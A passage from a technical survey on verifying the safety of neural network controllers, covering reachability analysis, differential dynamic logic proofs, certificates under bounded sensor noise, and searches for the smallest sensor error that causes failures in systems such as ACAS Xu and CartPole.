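For the one-number plant with |u| ≤ 0.1 and h = 1 − |x|, the states that can stay safe for k steps are those with |x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5/1.2ᵏ. The limit is 0.789 for three steps and 0.741 for four, which is why the run from 0.75 stayed safe for exactly three steps. As k grows, the sets shrink towards |x| ≤ 0.5, the largest set of states that can stay safe indefinitely.

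In continuous time, the repeated formula becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If there are disturbances, the equation takes a maximum over the controller's actions and a minimum over the disturbances. The usual solvers store W on a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables.

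Faster hardware has raised this limit very little. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a pursuit problem with four state variables on a workstation graphics processor. With 31 grid points per variable, about 924,000 in all, the computation took 16 milliseconds. With 51, it took 220 milliseconds, too long for a loop that runs thirty times a second. Even on the coarser grid, the twelve-variable quadrotor from the reachability competition would need 8 × 10¹⁷ points, or about three million terabytes at four bytes per point.

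A grid solution is also an approximation. In the four-variable cases, Weekly and Bayen report that their solver and a reference solver disagreed by about 0.35 on values that span about 2.6, so the sign of W near the boundary is not reliable at that resolution. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) accounts for this error with a lower bound on the value function that also holds between the grid points. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, avoids the grid by training a neural network to represent the value function, on problems with up to 80 dimensions. The learned value function must still be verified before it can be used to prove safety.

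Like a control barrier function, W describes what the best possible controller could do. To analyse a particular network, one replaces the maximum over u with the network's action.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Control engineers have already proved many rules for safe driving and flying, so searching for new certificates in those cases would be wasteful. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) presents a way to carry such proofs over to a neural network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that combine computing steps with differential equations. Its central formula, [α]φ, means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

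In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) explain the method with a simplified model of a car. The car is at position p and must keep p > 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds.

1. State a control envelope, which is a rule that permits many actions. Here the rule permits any v with p + Tv > 0.
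2. Prove that every controller within the envelope is safe for ever. The invariant is p > 0. Until the controller next runs, the car stays between p and p + Tv, and both are positive.
3. Derive a formula that tests whether a given action obeys the envelope. A technique called ModelPlex does this automatically.
4. Prove that the network N obeys the formula at every state in the invariant set: if p > 0, then p + T·N(p) > 0.

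The last step is to verify an open-loop property that involves neither time nor a differential equation. The proof in step 2 already covers both, and it remains valid when engineers retrain the network.

Networks are harder to verify against realistic envelopes. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise control example, a car approaches another at relative speed v from distance p and can brake with deceleration B. The invariant is p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp, which means that full braking would still prevent a collision. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot handle the v² term. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N3V, first replaces such terms with linear bounds. When it finds a possible counterexample, it computes the surrounding region in which the ReLU network is linear and checks the original formula there with exact arithmetic. This makes the tool sound and complete for ReLU networks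 and polynomial formulas.

A network trained to imitate a predictive controller can inherit a guarantee in a similar way. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) designs the original controller to tolerate a certain error in its actions. If the network's actions always stay within that error, the original controller's invariant set remains invariant when the network is in control. For a system with random disturbances, the result holds only with a stated probability.

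### Aircraft, cars and a Zeppelin

Teuber and colleagues applied N3V to the VerticalCAS networks, each of which has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They took the envelope from an earlier proof about collision avoidance. The analysis covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet, climb rates up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Regions with a forbidden advisory |
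|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

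In one of the failures, the system's advisory changes from climb to descend, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close. The two "safe" verdicts have no time limit, but they cover only intruders in level flight and exclude the network's "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder could also climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found collisions for both of these networks.

Teuber and colleagues used the cruise control example to compare N3V with four finite-horizon tools. They gave those four tools only 0.009 per cent of the state space, for a network with four layers of 64 neurons. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict. N3V took 124 seconds to prove a retrained version of the network safe for unlimited time across the whole range, except for a small region at distances below 0.08. The comparison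 is a little unfair to the other tools, since the 124 seconds leave out the human work of stating and proving the envelope. People do that work only once, however, and a new network needs only the automatic part.

Other case studies show that good test results can be weak evidence of safety. A network steered a Zeppelin through random gusts for 30,000 steps without a crash, yet N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to occur in the tests.

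Prebet and colleagues had a similar experience with a highway car that can brake, coast or accelerate. In their model, the car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time, even if its own brakes work at their weakest and the other car's at their strongest. The first network broke this rule in 14,917 regions. They trained a second network with other cars braking hard at random, and it completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car without a crash. Verification still found 11,059 regions where it broke the rule, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of those cases, full braking also led to a crash, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps had caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

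### What each method needs and what a failure means

| Method | What the user must supply | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reachability | plant model, starting set, time limit | this network is safe from these starts until the time limit |
| Lyapunov function | a candidate V, a box, κ and ρ | this network stays in S for ever and converges to the target |
| Barrier function | a candidate h | this network stays safe for ever from every start with h ≥ 0 |
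| Control barrier function | a candidate h, action limits | some controller can stay safe for ever |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | plant model, action limits, a grid | which states some controller can keep safe |
| Dynamic logic | an envelope, an invariant and a proof of both | every controller within the envelope, including this network, is safe for ever |

Finite-horizon reachability requires the least work from its user and is the natural choice for a manoeuvre that ends, such as a landing. It also works for starting sets with no known certificate. For a controller that runs continuously, the extra work of finding an invariant set is hard to avoid.

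A failed search for a certificate proves nothing about the system. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) converges to zero from every starting state. The simple candidate V = x² + y² fails because the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), which raises V from 1 to 4.25. A verifier would correctly return "falsified", but the counterexample rules out only this candidate. V = x² + 16y² works, because it falls by at least a third at every step.

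A safe system can still fail verification. Every safe system has an invariant set, namely the set of all states it can reach, but that set may be too complicated for the chosen type of function to describe. Even with a valid V, the threshold ρ may be too high, or the verifier may run out of time. In dynamic logic, the proof fails if the network leaves the envelope, even though the network may recover at the next step. Prebet and colleagues therefore ran simulations from their counterexample regions to find actual crashes.

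A concrete failing run refutes a safety claim. So does a starting state outside the largest safe set, if that set was computed reliably. In the one-number example with the actuator limit, no certificate can include x = 0.6, because from there the state passes 1 on the ninth step whatever the network does.

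## Proving safety under a stated amount of sensor error

The invariant sets and certificates described so far assume that the network receives the true state. A proof of safety under bounded noise instead covers every sequence of sensor errors within a fixed bound D, including errors that an attacker chooses while watching the system.

In the one-number example, the network now receives x + e instead of x. Its action becomes u = −(x + e), so

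x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − (x(t) + e(t)) = 0.2x(t) − e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ D.

Unlike most systems, this one allows a short calculation. From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next state has size at most 0.2 + D, so the set [−1, 1] is invariant exactly when D is at most 0.8. With D = 0.9, for example, a state of 1 and an error of −0.9 give a next state of 1.1. When D is above 0.8, starting closer to zero does not help, because a constant error of −D drives the state from 0 towards 1.25D, which is greater than 1.

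A bound of 0.8 allows large sensor errors. At x = 0.5, the sensor may read −0.3, and the network then pushes x the wrong way, to 0.9. The system still stays safe because each step shrinks the existing offset to a fifth of its size, so repeated pushes in the wrong direction can't add up for long.

### Sensor errors and disturbances

A gust of wind acts on the plant directly, while a sensor error acts only through the controller, which may amplify it. Suppose the controller is u = −K(x + e) and a gust adds d to the next state. Then

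x(t+1) = (1.2 − K)x(t) − Ke(t) + d(t).

The table gives the largest sensor error and the largest gust, each acting alone, for which [−1, 1] is still invariant.

| K | Largest sensor error | Largest gust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The controller with K = 1.5 tolerates stronger gusts than the one with K = 0.7, but much less sensor error. A proof of robustness to disturbances is therefore little evidence of robustness to sensor error unless the model passes that error through the network.

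### Robust actions and safe runs

Actions that are robust to sensor error are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe run. In the example, a sensor error of 0.8 changes the action by 0.8 at every step, yet the loop always stays safe.

The reverse happens with the actuator limit of 0.1 from the previous section. No sensor error can change the action by more than 0.2, but a change of 0.1 can be enough to make the plant unsafe. If the state is 0.5 and a single reading is wrong by −0.5, the network receives 0 and does nothing. The state then moves to 0.6, and from there no later action can keep the plant within 1. With this actuator, [−0.5, 0.5] is invariant only for D up to 0.4.

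One-step certificates carry over to the whole run if the controller picks from a finite list of actions and no permitted error can change its choice at any state along the run. The run with errors is then identical to the run without them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes such certificates for deep Q-networks, which score every available action and take the one with the highest score. In some settings, including the Atari game Pong, every action was certified. If n steps along a run are not certified and each has m possible actions, the worst case is one of mⁿ possible runs. (The paper prints nᵐ, apparently by mistake.) Twenty such steps with three actions each give 3.5 billion runs. If actions are continuous, sensor error nearly always changes them a little, so a certificate can only bound the change.

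### Worst-case action values

A controller that flags a decision as sensitive still needs to choose an action. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) propose a method for this, CARRL, in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A deep Q-network's score Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's score over all true states consistent with the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

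The lower bound on an action's score comes from linear relaxation. Suppose relaxation shows that the score is at least 3p − 2v + 1, where p is a position and v a speed, and the sensors report p = 2 and v = 1. The expression equals 5 at those readings. If the position may be off by 0.5 and the speed by 0.1, the lower bound is 5 − 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 3.3. Because this last step is a formula instead of a search, CARRL can run while the robot moves. Earlier tools used a single error limit for all inputs, which suits pixels but not a mixture of metres and radians.

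Suppose "accelerate" scores 9 at the observed state but between −8 and 10 at nearby states, while "brake" scores 5 at the observed state and between 4 and 6 at nearby ones. An ordinary Q-network accelerates because that action scores higher at the observed state, but CARRL brakes because braking has the higher lower bound. CARRL also returns a certificate, the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. Here the certificate is 10 − 4 = 6, which means that a controller that knew the true state could have scored at most 6 more.

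This certifies the value of one decision, as measured by the network's own scores. Everett and colleagues assume that training found the optimal scores. If the network wrongly gives a high score to a collision course, the robot crashes even though the certificate is correct. Their evidence about whole runs comes from simulated experiments with a cart-pole and with a robot that avoids pedestrians by choosing among 11 changes of heading. Noise and attacks reduced the ordinary network's performance, and CARRL recovered much of the loss.

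Many sensors have errors with no fixed limit, such as Gaussian noise. Everett and colleagues suggest setting the bound to two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of readings. This gives a weak guarantee over a whole run, because if the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred readings all stay within the bound is about 0.6 per cent.

### Randomised smoothing of policies

Randomised smoothing derives its certificates from sampling, without analysing the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues introduced it for classifiers in 2019, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and returns the class the network predicts most often. If that class has a probability p above one half, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the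 result, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.23. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended the idea to controllers in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation. They run it many times without an attack, record the distribution of total reward, and derive a lower bound on the expected total reward under attack. The attacker has a budget B, which limits the combined Euclidean length of all the errors in a run. If a fraction p of the runs without an attack has some property, then at least

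Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

of the runs under attack have it too.

If the property is safety and 99 per cent of runs are safe without an attack, at least 90.8 per cent are safe under an attack with B = σ. When the noise in a single measurement is bounded by D at each step, the budget B over T steps can reach D√T. With D = 0.1σ, 100 steps give B = σ, while 2,500 steps give B = 5σ and the guaranteed fraction drops to 0.4 per cent. The method therefore suits short runs. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to find a lower bound on the mean reward without first estimating the distribution.

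*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses local smoothing, which averages the action scores around each observation, to certify that the action there stays the same. It uses global smoothing, which adds noise throughout the run, to certify a lower bound on the total reward over a fixed number of steps. Another algorithm combines local smoothing with an adaptive search to tighten the reward bound. The paper uses these certificates to compare existing robust training methods on two Atari games, a highway driving task and CartPole.

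No CROP certificate proves safety by itself. Whether a reward bound rules out a crash depends on how the designers defined the reward. If a perfect run earns 100 points and a crash subtracts 5, a certified reward of 90 does not rule out a crash. But in the usual version of CartPole, which gives one point per step until the pole falls, a certified reward equal to the full episode length would mean that the pole never fell.

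### Invariant sets under persistent errors

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, certify the state itself, for an attacker who can disturb the loop at every step for ever. Their algorithm looks for limits that support one another:

1. Assume that the measurement never exceeds some limit ȳ.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the action over all such measurements.
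3. Compute the largest measurement that actions and errors within their bounds could ever produce.
4. If the result is at most ȳ, the limits hold for ever. Otherwise, raise ȳ and repeat.

Step 3 requires a linear plant, possibly with a bounded modelling error, so that the effects of past inputs can be added together. In an unstable plant, this sum would grow without bound. The algorithm therefore moves a linear part of the controller into the plant, and the verifier checks only the remainder.

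In the one-number example, moving u = −y into the plant, where y = x + e, leaves x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) − e(t) + r(t), where r is the remainder. If the state starts at zero, inputs of size at most 1 can bring it to at most 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, so |x| is at most 1.25 times the sum of the bounds on |e| and |r|. The true remainder is zero, which gives |x| ≤ 1.25D and again the limit D = 0.8. But linear relaxation with slope 0.5 and no splitting only shows that |r| is at most half of ȳ, so the algorithm proves |x| ≤ 1 only for D up to 0.2, a quarter of the true limit.

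Traditional robust control describes the network more crudely, using a Lipschitz-type bound that limits the action to a fixed multiple of the measurement. Wang and colleagues prove that their method succeeds whenever the traditional method does. Their method also works for controllers that have no such bound because their output jumps between discrete levels.

Wang and colleagues compared the new method with the older Lipschitz method on a linearised cart-pole with a small ReLU network and errors in the measured pole angle. The Lipschitz method certified errors of at most 0.014 degrees. With the pole allowed to tilt by 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, or about 0.074 degrees. The comparison favours the Lipschitz method, because they estimated its Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only underestimate it.

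They also designed an attack that times its errors to the loop's natural swing. Random errors of up to 0.07 degrees never tilted the pole by more than 0.073 degrees in a million steps (five and a half hours of simulated time). The designed sequence tilted it by 0.44 degrees in 50 seconds. The largest deviation in a long random test can therefore be several times smaller than the deviation a designed sequence can cause.

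For nonlinear plants, the Lyapunov argument of the previous section also handles sensor error. That argument allowed every disturbance the same increase ν in V. The full theorem in Li and colleagues' tutorial lets the allowance ψ(w) depend on the disturbance w. The verifier checks that, for all x and w in their boxes, at least one of these conditions holds:

- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), and the next state lies in the box B;
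- V(x) > ρ;
- ψ(w) > ν.

If ν ≤ κρ as well, every run that starts in B with V ≤ ρ stays there. The tutorial states the theorem for disturbances in general, so to cover sensor error the user has to feed x + w into the network inside the formula.

In the example, V = x², ψ(w) = 1.25w², κ = 0.8 and ρ = 1 satisfy the first condition. The remaining requirement is 1.25D² ≤ 0.8, or D ≤ 0.8, so the theorem gives the exact limit. With κ = 0.9, the smallest quadratic ψ that satisfies the first condition is about 1.67w², and the proof only works up to D = 0.73. A proof at D = 0.75 would then fail because of the choice of κ, even though 0.75 is within the exact limit.

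### Hamilton–Jacobi verification with an uncertain state

The Hamilton–Jacobi value function describes the best that any controller could do if it knew the true state. Under sensor error, two states that need opposite actions can produce the same reading, so no controller may be able to do that well. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the problem by fixing the controller first. Nothing is then left to choose except the errors and disturbances, and the computation can treat both as an opponent's moves. In discrete time and without disturbances, the recursion becomes

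Wₖ₊₁(x) = min( h(x), min over |e| ≤ D of Wₖ(f(x, π(x + e))) ).

The inner minimum has an exact solution for a simple controller. For a network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the actions that the errors can cause at each state, and let the opponent choose any action within those bounds. The bounds may include actions that no error could cause, so the result is conservative.

Lin and colleagues first tested an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple rule turns the estimates into steering. They measured the estimation errors on test images from a flight simulator and set the noise bound to cover a chosen share of them. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, it is safe for 20 seconds when the bound covers up to 99.68 per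 cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent, the worst sequence of errors drives it off the runway, though it remains safe with other steering gains.

The guarantee holds only if every error in the run stays within the bound. In testing, about one error in 300 exceeded it. At ten images per second, that would be about one every half minute, although a single larger error need not cause a failure.

The second test was a lunar rover whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point, with random errors, for the predictive controller that the rover's network imitates. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton–Jacobi computation found. Lin and colleagues also used the results to work out how long the rover can safely drive with its headlights off.

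On a simplified version with one obstacle, the set of states that the set-based tool NNV could not rule out as dangerous was 1.9 times as large as the new method's after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. Part of this difference may be numerical error, because NNV encloses the true set while the new method's grid solution only approximates it. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the new method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

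### Cameras

Every certificate above requires the set of observations possible in a given state. For a position sensor, this set is an interval around the true value. No formula gives the set of images that a camera might take from a given spot on a runway, because the images also depend on the light, skid marks, and where the dashes of the centreline fall. Approximating this set by allowing a small change to every pixel of one photograph mostly adds images that no camera would take, and leaves out the photograph taken from a metre further on.

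One solution is to bound the error in the state estimate and ignore the images from then on, as in the taxiing test above. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, compute such a bound instead of measuring it. They start from a limit on the change to each image, bound the range of state estimates the perception network can produce, and compute the states the plant can reach with estimates in that range. The calculation assumes that the network estimates the state perfectly from undisturbed images. They note that bounding the network's error on undisturbed images is very challenging in general. A measured bound includes this error, but only for images like those in the test set.

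Another solution is to train a network to generate images and verify the controller on those. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for the same taxiing problem and steering rule in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They collected 10,000 simulator images from a wing camera on a Cessna along 200 metres of one runway. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from the simulator's. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that affects the image.

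Because the generator's output is the controller's input, the two can be joined into one network. This network takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the extra numbers, then used these bounds to find every cell the aircraft might enter next. A cell is safe if no chain of such moves leads off the runway.

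The proof covers nearly every position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is close to the edge and pointing outwards, and it probably cannot turn in time. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. This result has no time limit, and it holds even if the extra numbers change arbitrarily from one image to the next.

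It does, however, assume that the generator can produce every image that the camera might deliver. Several choices narrowed that set:

- The controller sees 8 × 16 grey pixels. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original images had 200 × 360 pixels in colour.
- A smaller network, which is easier to verify, imitates the original generator.
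- The extra numbers range from −0.8 to 0.8 instead of −1 to 1, because values near the ends often produced images with visible flaws.
- All training images come from one stretch of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

Katz and colleagues tested the assumption by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. The distances were mostly small, but an exact match is unlikely for any image, so the proof may not cover even the images that the generator learned from. As a next step, they suggest allowing a small change to every generated pixel, which could close this gap.

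A poor generator can also make a proof easier. One of their alternative generators produced only views from between the centreline dashes. A controller that fails whenever a dash comes into view could pass verification with that generator, so a proof of this kind should include a measure of how well the generator covers real images.

The verdict also depends on the control rate. The original study assumed one steering decision per second. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) repeated the analysis at other rates.

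| Steering decisions per second | Share of the state space verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

Faster control should make the aircraft safer, so the decline comes from the method of analysis. After every step, the analysis rounds the aircraft's position outwards to whole cells, each about 17 centimetres wide. At a hundred steps per second, the computed position can drift sideways by one cell per step, or about 17 metres per second, while the aircraft taxis at only 5 metres per second.

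For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin. The verified share of 84 per cent is proven only if the network stays within those margins. For about 80 per cent of the cells, α,β-CROWN and nnenum could not determine whether it does, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per cell. In a few cells, they found that the network exceeded the margins by about 5 per cent. Widening the margins by 10 per cent reduced the verified share only to 83 per cent, but the margins in most cells remained unconfirmed.

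Researchers have had less success with emergency braking, in which one network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a front camera and a second network sets the brakes 20 times per second. A 2025 study replaced the camera with an image generator and checked starting states divided into a 100 × 100 grid of cells. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still describes this benchmark as unsolved.

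## Finding the smallest sensor noise that causes a failure

Proving that a controller is safe at one bound on sensor noise doesn't show how much more noise it could tolerate. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds the limit for controllers that choose from a finite list of actions. From a given starting state, it computes the smallest noise bound at which some run of a given length becomes unsafe. It also returns the false readings that cause the failure, so an engineer can replay the run.

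A run's noise is its largest error at any single step. Sensor accuracy is usually stated the same way, as a limit on each reading rather than on the total error over a run. Because one observation can mix feet with radians, Krish and colleagues divide each variable's error by that variable's range and take the largest result as the error for that step. Since only the largest error counts, all the readings can be wrong by the full amount at once.

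### Turning sensor errors into a tree

A sensor can be wrong in infinitely many ways, but an error affects the plant only by changing the network's action. If the true state is x and the network picks action a, the plant moves to the same next state whatever false reading led to a. If the network has five actions to choose from, the plant therefore has at most five possible next states from x, and it is enough to compute the smallest error that makes the network choose each action.

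The possible runs form a tree. Its nodes are true states, its edges are actions, and each edge carries the smallest error that triggers its action. The search works like this:

1. At the current state, give error 0 to the action that the network picks from a correct reading.
2. For every other action, compute the smallest error that makes the network pick it.
3. Add these edges to a queue that holds all unexplored edges of the tree.
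4. Take the edge with the smallest error out of the queue and simulate one step under its action.
5. If the new state is unsafe, stop. If the run has reached its maximum length, return to step 4. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new state.

Step 2 is a binary search that calls an open-loop verifier several times. For a box of readings around the true state, the verifier either proves that none of them triggers the action or returns one that does. If a box that allows errors of 8 per cent contains a reading that triggers the action and a box that allows 4 per cent does not, the next box allows 6 per cent. Krish and colleagues used the verifier nnenum and stopped when the remaining interval was 0.01 per cent of the sensor's range, which takes 14 halvings from the full range. For a sensor that measures distances up to 60,760 feet, that interval is 6 feet.

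### A small tree with numbers

The one-number system needs a small change because its network can output any action. The plant is still x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), but the controller now has only two actions. It pushes by −0.5 if the reading is zero or positive, and by +0.5 if the reading is negative. It pushes in the wrong direction only if the reading has the wrong sign, which requires an error about as large as x itself. The run starts at x = 0.7 and lasts at most four steps, and a state is unsafe if |x| > 1.

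| Error of the edge | Wrong push | States that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | from 0.7 to 0.34, −0.09, 0.39, −0.03 |
| 0.09 | at −0.09 | −0.61, −0.23 |
| 0.34 | at 0.34 | 0.91, 0.59, 0.21 |
| 0.39 | at 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 0.59 | at 0.59 | 1.21 (unsafe) |

The failing run goes through 0.7, 0.34, 0.91, 0.59 and 1.21. The sensor is wrong twice, by 0.34 and 0.59, and the noise of the run is the larger error, 0.59.

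A single error of 0.70 at the start would also cause a failure, because the wrong push moves the state straight to 1.34. The errors in the run above add up to 0.93, so a search that minimized the total error would have returned this run instead. But for a sensor that is accurate to within 0.6, only the largest error matters, because the limit applies to each error separately. Such a sensor could produce the errors of 0.34 and 0.59 in the run above, but not an error of 0.70.

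### Why the result is minimal

Suppose the search returns a run with noise D, but another unsafe run of permitted length has a smaller noise D′. When the search took the edge with error D, it had not yet completed the other run, or it would have stopped there. The other run therefore had a first unexplored edge, which was in the queue because the search had already reached the state before it. That edge's error was at most D′, and so less than D. Since the search always takes the edge with the smallest error in the queue, it would have taken that edge first, which is a contradiction.

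By the same reasoning, even an unfinished search gives a lower bound on the noise needed to cause a failure. Every unsafe run that the search has not found contains an edge in the queue, so the run's noise is at least the smallest error in the queue. In the example, that error is 0.39 after the third row of the table, which proves that every four-step run from 0.7 is safe if the errors stay at or below 0.38.

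The published pseudocode for the search returns the error of the last edge, but the noise of the run is the largest error on the whole path. The largest error exceeds the last one whenever the final step towards the failure needs little or no error, so a program that follows the pseudocode exactly can report too little noise.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The search can also start from an unsafe state. For each action, the program runs the plant backwards to find the previous state, and the verifier computes the smallest sensor error that makes the controller choose that action in that state. The search ends when it reaches a safe starting state, and the proof of minimality still applies.

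Krish and colleagues used this backward version for ACAS Xu because the collision states, which lie on a 500-foot circle around the intruder, are far fewer than the possible starting states. They counted a state as a safe start once the network would advise "clear of conflict" twice in a row. A forward search needs a maximum run length, because a well-trained controller may never fail without noise, and the search would then follow its error-free run forever. A backward search needs no such limit, since with enough noise it eventually reaches a safe state.

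### Results on four systems

Besides ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement learning problems and a formation-flying task called Dubins Rejoin, in which the network steers a wingman towards a position near a lead aircraft.

| System | Actions | Failure | Smallest noise found, as share of sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | aircraft within 500 ft of each other | 0.6% |
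| Dubins Rejoin | 16 | wingman within 150 ft of the lead | 7.2% |
| CartPole | 2 | pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, or cart leaves the track | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | craft lands outside the pad or drifts too far sideways | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract speaks of deviations under 1 per cent, which fits only ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander.

The percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the input ranges. For ACAS Xu, 0.63 per cent means an error of 385 feet in the distance and 2.3 degrees in each of two angles. If the distance range were half as wide, the same 385 feet would be 1.27 per cent. The angle errors are also larger than they look, because at 36,000 feet, 2.3 degrees moves the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 1,400 feet.

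The low figure for Lunar Lander is partly due to where the craft starts. In the worst run, it starts 0.45 units to one side of the centre, and landing more than 0.5 units away counts as a failure. The search is precise to 0.01 per cent, which is a tenth of the result. Krish and colleagues left out many other starting states that led to a crash without any noise.

For ACAS Xu, they repeated the search with errors in only some of the sensors.

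| Readings with errors | Smallest noise | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | above 10% | above 6,076 ft |
| Direction to the intruder | 1.38% | 5.0° |
| Intruder's heading | 2.25% | 8.1° |
| Distance and direction | 1.30% | 787 ft, 4.7° |
| Distance and heading | 2.14% | 1,301 ft, 7.7° |
| Direction and heading | 0.85% | 3.1° |
| All three | 0.63% | 385 ft, 2.3° |

If an engineer can protect only one sensor, the best choice is the one that measures the direction to the intruder. Keeping that reading correct raises the smallest noise that causes a collision from 0.63 to 2.14 per cent, while protecting the distance reading raises it only to 0.85 per cent.

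No failure in the four systems came from a single wrong reading. In ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, most failing runs had errors in more than three quarters of their steps, while in the other two systems most had errors in fewer than half. But the search minimises the size of the largest error, not the number of errors, so a different run at the same noise level may fail with fewer errors.

The largest error tended to come shortly before the failure in ACAS Xu and CartPole, but often came at the start in Dubins Rejoin and Lunar Lander. Adding sensor checks only when danger is near would therefore miss the largest error in many Dubins Rejoin and Lunar Lander runs. In CartPole, the smallest errors that caused a failure tended to push the cart to the right, which showed that the controller was lopsided.

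### Comparison with attacks

Researchers who attack learned controllers look for harmful errors without proving that they are the smallest. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) defines the attacker's problem as choosing an error of at most ε at every step to minimize the total reward. If the attacker knows the plant and the reward, and both are differentiable, they can use gradient descent on the whole run. Otherwise, attackers commonly solve the simpler problem of finding the error that changes the current action most, ignoring its effect on the rest of the run.

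Krish and colleagues ran three published attacks on 50 CartPole trials for which their search had already found a failure at 1.6 per cent noise.

| Attack | How it chooses errors | First success | Success in every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP attack | a second network, trained to lower the controller's reward | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point attack | a model predicts which consecutive steps to attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
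| Strategic attack | attacks when the controller strongly prefers one action | 14.7% | 23.9% |

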